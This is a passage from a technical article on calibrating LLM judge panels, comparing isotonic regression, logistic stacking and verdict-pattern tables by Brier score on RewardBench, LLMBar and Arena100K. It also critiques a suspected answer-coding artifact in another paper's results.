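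Isotonic regression sorts the labelled comparisons by confidence and fits a series of steps that never go down, without assuming a particular formula. Where accuracy falls as confidence rises, it merges the neighbouring groups. If three equally large groups have accuracies of 70%, 85% and 80% in order of confidence, the last two both get 82.5%. For the judge that was underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 90%, it would replace those figures with 70% and 80%, which no value of *T* could do.

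The flexibility of isotonic regression requires more labels, because each step is estimated from the comparisons in it. Merging groups also gives them the same confidence, which removes any difference between them. Because isotonic regression can't reverse the groups' order, it doesn't fully correct the fall in accuracy among a judge's most confident verdicts.

### Panels of judges with few labels

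With a panel of judges, a tester also has to decide how to combine the verdicts before or during calibration. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared several ways to do this in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, using seven judges, including Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each judge gave only a verdict of A, B or tie, and the calibration method turned the seven verdicts into a probability.

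One option averages the votes and applies isotonic regression. Another, logistic stacking, gives each judge its own weight and adds up the weighted votes to get the log-odds. A third uses a table of how often A was better for each pattern of verdicts. The table can represent any interaction between judges, but seven judges with three possible verdicts each produce 3⁷ = 2,187 patterns, far more than a few hundred labels can cover. Zhu and colleagues therefore let the table use fewer judges when that worked better on separate labelled data.

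The results below are Brier scores, which reflect discrimination as well as calibration. The judges saw every pair in both orders, so a constant probability of 0.5 would score 0.25. Arena100K contains votes from Chatbot Arena users. LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which answer follows the instructions, and includes some pairs designed to mislead them.

| Method | RewardBench (800 labels) | LLMBar (300 labels) | Arena100K (400 labels) |
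|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.032 | 0.219 | 0.234 |
| Average vote with isotonic regression | 0.022 | 0.245 | 0.231 |
| Logistic stacking | 0.021 | 0.181 | 0.228 |
| Table of verdict patterns | 0.025 | 0.203 | 0.233 |
| Reliability estimated from agreement | 0.024 | 0.238 | 0.235 |

The choice of method mattered most on LLMBar, where the calibrated average vote was barely better than a constant 0.5 and worse than the best single judge. Logistic stacking was much better than either. Isotonic regression can't identify the more reliable judges once their votes have been averaged. On Arena100K, every method scored close to 0.25, so calibration couldn't make up for how weakly the judges' verdicts predicted users' preferences.

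The last row comes from a model that estimates each judge's reliability from its agreement with the others and uses labels only for the final calibration. Its poor result on LLMBar fits the concern about Qian and colleagues' parameter, although the two models differ. If several judges prefer the same misleading answers, their agreement makes them look reliable.

Simple combination methods had lower error than tables of verdict patterns in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, and the difference was clearly larger than chance in 11. Extra labels helped far more on some datasets than on others. The error of the selected simple method fell from 0.221 with 20 labels to 0.183 with 300 on LLMBar, but only from 0.237 with 50 labels to 0.232 with 400 on Arena100K. These budgets exclude the labels used to choose the judges and the method, which added 200 on LLMBar.

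*Calibrate, Don't Curate* makes the stronger claim that, for large panels, testers with labelled data should usually keep weak judges and calibrate the whole panel. Part of the reasoning is sound. A judge that is right 30% of the time on two-way choices is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because a calibrator can reverse its verdicts. With unlimited labels, an extra judge can't make the best possible predictions worse.

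The experimental evidence is much less convincing. After calibration, the accuracy of a majority vote on JudgeBench rose from 70% to 100%. The calibrator's only input is the share of votes for an answer, so it could reach 100% from the votes alone only if one cut-off separated all the right answers from the wrong ones. More likely, the correct answer always had the same code in the data, and the calibrator could learn to choose that code regardless of the votes. With isotonic regression, the log loss was 0.001 on all four benchmarks, which is what a calibrator would get by always giving the correct answer the maximum permitted probability of 0.999. If the code was constant, the comparison between full and reduced panels is weak evidence about judges. A tester can prevent this problem by randomising which answer is coded as the first.

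Zhu and colleagues' results are better evidence on whether to keep every judge. With tables of verdict patterns, using all seven judges gave a higher error than using a selected subset on every dataset (0.211 versus 0.203 on LLMBar, for example). With the simple methods, where each judge added only one weight to estimate, weak judges did little harm, and all seven judges did as well as a selected subset or very slightly better.
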